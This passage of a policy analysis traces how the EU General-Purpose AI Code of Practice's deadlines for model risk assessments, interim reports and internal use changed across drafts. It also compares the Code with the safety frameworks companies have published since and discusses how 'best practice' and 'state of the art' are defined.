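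In March, the drafters kept the two- to fourfold range but added other possible milestones, such as the end of a phase of reinforcement learning or a set score on a test. They wanted the Code to remain usable as technology changed. OpenAI dropped its twofold rule five weeks later. If a model's effective compute rose sixteenfold during training, the December example would have meant two to four assessments. The final Code gives no figure and leaves the number of assessments to the developer.

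The assessments also became lighter. The December draft would have had developers identify, analyse and evaluate the risks at every listed point, though with different methods at different stages. In the final Code, light evaluations are normally enough during training.

The final Code also drops two requirements from the March draft. The first would have required developers to consider at each milestone whether, before the next one, the model might reach a risk tier for which they lacked adequate safeguards, and to have those safeguards ready in time. The second would have required procedures for identifying changes serious enough to "warrant pausing development" while the developer assessed the risk further. The final Code keeps a general duty to act on risks that will soon become unacceptable, but does not mention pausing a training run.

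The drafters' most important change may have been to the rule on internal use. The December draft required an assessment before a developer deployed a model "internally or externally", which would have largely avoided the present dispute over whether a company's own use of a model counts as placing it on the market. By March, the drafters had dropped this deadline. They said they had shortened this part of the Code mainly to remove overlaps, but did not mention internal deployment in their explanation.

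The drafters did not loosen every requirement. In December, they proposed that developers repeat all evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier every six months, and half of those for lower tiers. They dropped this requirement in March to avoid "unnecessary work", then restored a narrower version in July. They also lengthened their example of an adequate public search for outside evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days (about four weeks).

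### The early report that Microsoft opposed

One deadline in the March draft had no obvious precedent in the companies' frameworks. Developers would have had four weeks after notifying the Commission to send the AI Office an "adequacy assessment" of their Framework for the planned model. The assessment would have covered how the company intended to build the model, what abilities it expected, any test results so far, and its plans for further tests and safeguards.

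The developer would also have had to describe risks that might arise during development, such as those from a model that made the company's researchers five times as productive, or one that did work normally done by a leading company's research teams for a similar total cost. If such risks were significant and the situation had materially changed, the developer would have had to update the report at later milestones, though not within 12 weeks of the last one.

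The first-time signatory that gives notice on 15 March 2027 and releases its model on 1 June would have had to submit this report by 12 April, giving the AI Office seven weeks before the release to ask about the model's expected risks. Under the final Code, the Office receives the company's Framework in April but might not receive a report on the model itself until the day of release.

Microsoft wanted the drafters to delete the reporting requirement. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that the report would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture", because most developers would have to write it before they had finished training. It considered the Framework and the later Model Report enough. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent these comments to the economy ministry in Berlin on 8 April 2025, according to the German parliament's register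 of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

Microsoft was right about the timing. In the example, the report was due a week before the main training run would end and before post-training would begin. But under the draft, the report would consist mainly of forecasts and plans, which are most useful before the results are known. A company-wide Framework is not a full substitute for that report.

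The final text leaves out these assessments, as Torchio and Goodger (2025) note in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They want the next revision of the Code to make developers share interim Model Reports before release, which would restore part of what the drafters removed. Light evaluations and the rule on acceptable risk both apply during development, so Torchio and Goodger go too far when they write that the Code has no safeguards against systemic risk at that stage. Their stronger point is that regulators may discover a dangerous new ability too late to act on it.

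Microsoft had less success with its other requests. It wanted outside testing to be voluntary, but the final Code normally requires it. It also wanted harmful manipulation removed from the list of compulsory risks, but it stayed on the list. The outcome on near misses was a compromise. They can be a reason to reopen an assessment, but companies don't have to file incident reports about them.

Other companies also complained about paperwork. The drafters wrote in March that many participants, "in particular providers", feared too many reports for too little benefit and preferred assessments after material changes rather than at fixed intervals. Twelve digital industry associations still found the March draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden that Code of Practice*.

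Other critics thought the drafters had already conceded too much. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. Their objection was about which risks developers must assess, but this also affects timing, because no deadline applies to a voluntary assessment.

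Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed the drafting process, claiming that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to it, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The Commission did hold separate workshops for model developers, but it also held meetings for national governments, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions plans for extra workshops with civil society. The drafters' notes show that they moved towards the companies' position on fixed intervals, but not whether they did so because of private access or the strength of the companies' arguments.

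### How much of the draft had a precedent

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, made the most systematic attempt to find out how much of the Code companies were already promising. For each safety measure in the March draft, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for relevant passages, including company frameworks and model cards, which describe a model and its tests. They found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most measures.

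This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of the Code's subjects, but weaker evidence about how strict the Code is. If the sample had 13 companies, five would be fewer than half. A quotation can also be relevant to a measure without showing that the company committed to it. For example, a company may say it assesses risk during training "as appropriate" without promising to set testing milestones in advance.

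The difference is especially important for deadlines. OpenAI's and Anthropic's old compute intervals were close precedents for the March draft's milestones. Testing before release was also common, and Anthropic had used a six-month testing interval since October 2024, two months before the drafters proposed reassessment every six months. But none of the three leading companies' frameworks set a deadline counted from a notice to a regulator.

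A company may also fail to follow what it has published, as Google did when it released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Or it may run careful tests that it never describes in public. Stelling and colleagues state that their study does not measure legal compliance or judge the companies' policies.

The study also used a draft of the Code for its comparison. It appeared on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code, in which the drafters had removed the adequacy assessments and rewritten the rules on milestones. A later table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) compares the final measures with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The Code's drafters could therefore copy only the practice of a small group of mostly American companies, and even the parts they borrowed may be new to other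 developers.

### What companies have published since

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the best public evidence of how a signatory has responded. It uses the Code's vocabulary, including Model Reports, trigger points and models that are "similarly safe or safer". Some of its timing promises seem to come from the new laws.

The clearest change is the decision every six months on whether to update Model Reports, which has no counterpart in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also times its yearly review of the document from the dates when the Code and California's law took effect, and will publish its reasons for any material change within California's 30-day limit. The company might still have reviewed and explained its procedures without the new rules, but it would have had no reason to choose these dates.

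The document also extends OpenAI's decisions about acceptable risk beyond release. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may also approve a model for "continued development and internal use". Measure 4.2 of the Code similarly covers all three. But if the risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards, and it does not promise in the document to stop developing or using the model as well.

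OpenAI has adopted a much lower threshold for severe harm too. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but probably not the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands of casualties.

The lower definition of harm may not lead OpenAI to act earlier. If it did, the top tier for cyberattacks should have moved too, but that tier still closely matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says the new document applies relevant parts of the framework to specific legal duties.

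The Code did not cause all of the changes companies have made since. OpenAI wrote one document for both the Code and California's law, and may have published it mainly because California's law required publication.

OpenAI is apparently the only one of the five main signatories discussed here to have labelled a public document as a summary of its Code Framework. The others have left different kinds of evidence:

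- **Anthropic** has put its most important new deadlines, for Risk Reports and for the analysis of certain internal models, in its voluntary policy, and keeps legal duties in separate documents.
- **Google DeepMind** extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the final Code. Since the Code has no separate deadline for internal use, this was more than a copy of its schedule.
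- **xAI** published its current framework on 20 August 2025, the same day as its late safety report on Grok 4. The AI Act's duties for new models had taken effect 18 days earlier.
- **Mistral AI** apparently still had no public framework at the end of 2025, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, it changed.

The dates for xAI suggest that the new rules had an effect, but the company already had a draft framework and might have finished it that summer anyway. The Future of Life Institute lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework under the date 14 July 2025, four days after the Code appeared, yet Meta refused to sign the Code that same month. A revision soon after the Code is therefore not in itself a sign of compliance.

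Some changes also went in the opposite direction from the Code. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the leading companies moved away from fixed testing intervals during training, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Signatories can make stricter promises to the AI Office than to the public, and may have done so, but their public frameworks do not show a general move towards earlier deadlines.

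### Existing practice or something more?

OpenAI's account of its own compliance supports the view that the Code mainly records what companies were already doing. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* documents its "current technical and organizational processes". If OpenAI could meet the Code largely by describing those processes, the Code changed little for it. But OpenAI has an interest in presenting its existing procedures as sufficient, and its public summary is weaker than the Code on several deadlines.

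The drafters wanted the Code to start from company practice and keep raising the standard as methods improved. In the March draft, they wrote that the Code should encourage companies to compete on safety and to advance the best available methods. If a company found a less burdensome method that was at least as safe, the drafters wanted other companies to be able to adopt it.

Meta and Microsoft also said that the text went further, but as a criticism. Meta's Joel Kaplan objected that the final Code of Practice went beyond the AI Act. Microsoft made the same complaint about parts of the March draft, especially compulsory external testing, because it argued that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external tests.

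These objections are about the law, however, and a rule can go beyond the Act without going beyond what companies already do. Leading developers gave outside testers access to some models before the Code required it. A company might do this willingly when it chose the tester and the dates, but oppose a rule that removed that choice. Microsoft argued that qualified evaluators were scarce and that compulsory tests would use up limited resources, which suggests it expected the rule to require extra work.

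Both views therefore have some support, for different parts of the Code. The general idea of testing before release and at points during training came from the companies. The Code went further than their frameworks by requiring them to report to a regulator by a certain date and normally to use independent evaluators for each systemic risk. The companies' lobbying is consistent with this, since they fought hardest over reports and outside tests.

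### Best practice and the state of the art

The Code's glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best for assessing and reducing those risks. These developers therefore help set the standard they must follow.

If five companies each test their models every month during training, monthly testing is probably best practice. If all five then decide that one test per training run is enough, that becomes best practice, even though nobody has amended the Code or shown that the risk has fallen. Something like this may have happened with rules that tie testing to compute intervals. In early 2025, a regulator could have cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules as examples of good practice. By 2026, neither company's public framework had such a rule.

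The companies would answer that they dropped the intervals because of what they learned about rushed tests and the limits of compute as a guide. Best practice should be able to change for reasons like these, but the definition does not distinguish changes that improve testing from those that only make it cheaper.

The Code often requires more than best practice. A company's Framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A company could therefore follow the same routine as all its competitors and still fall short. For example, if researchers showed that dangerous abilities can appear before compute doubles, a single test per training run might no longer be enough, even if every developer did the same.

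This helps only if someone other than the developers can decide what the state of the art is. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a memo also published by The Future Society (2026), points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains what makes a safety practice state of the art. It argues that a process involving the wider community of experts should determine this.

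Involving outside experts would keep the standard from depending only on company practice, but it would not by itself produce a testing schedule, because experts disagree about how suddenly abilities appear. The drafters also wrote, in both December and March, that a state-of-the-art Framework need not be the most thorough or the most conservative one. A developer that runs few tests during training could rely on that statement, at least until the AI Office set out a stricter view.

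Light evaluations also face a lower standard. They need not use state-of-the-art methods, and their trigger points need only be "appropriate". The AI Office could still argue that the trigger points are part of the Framework, which must be state of the art as a whole. OpenAI has publicly promised to keep its *Frontier Governance Framework* state of the art, so the AI Office could ask the company why light evaluations "from time to time" are enough.
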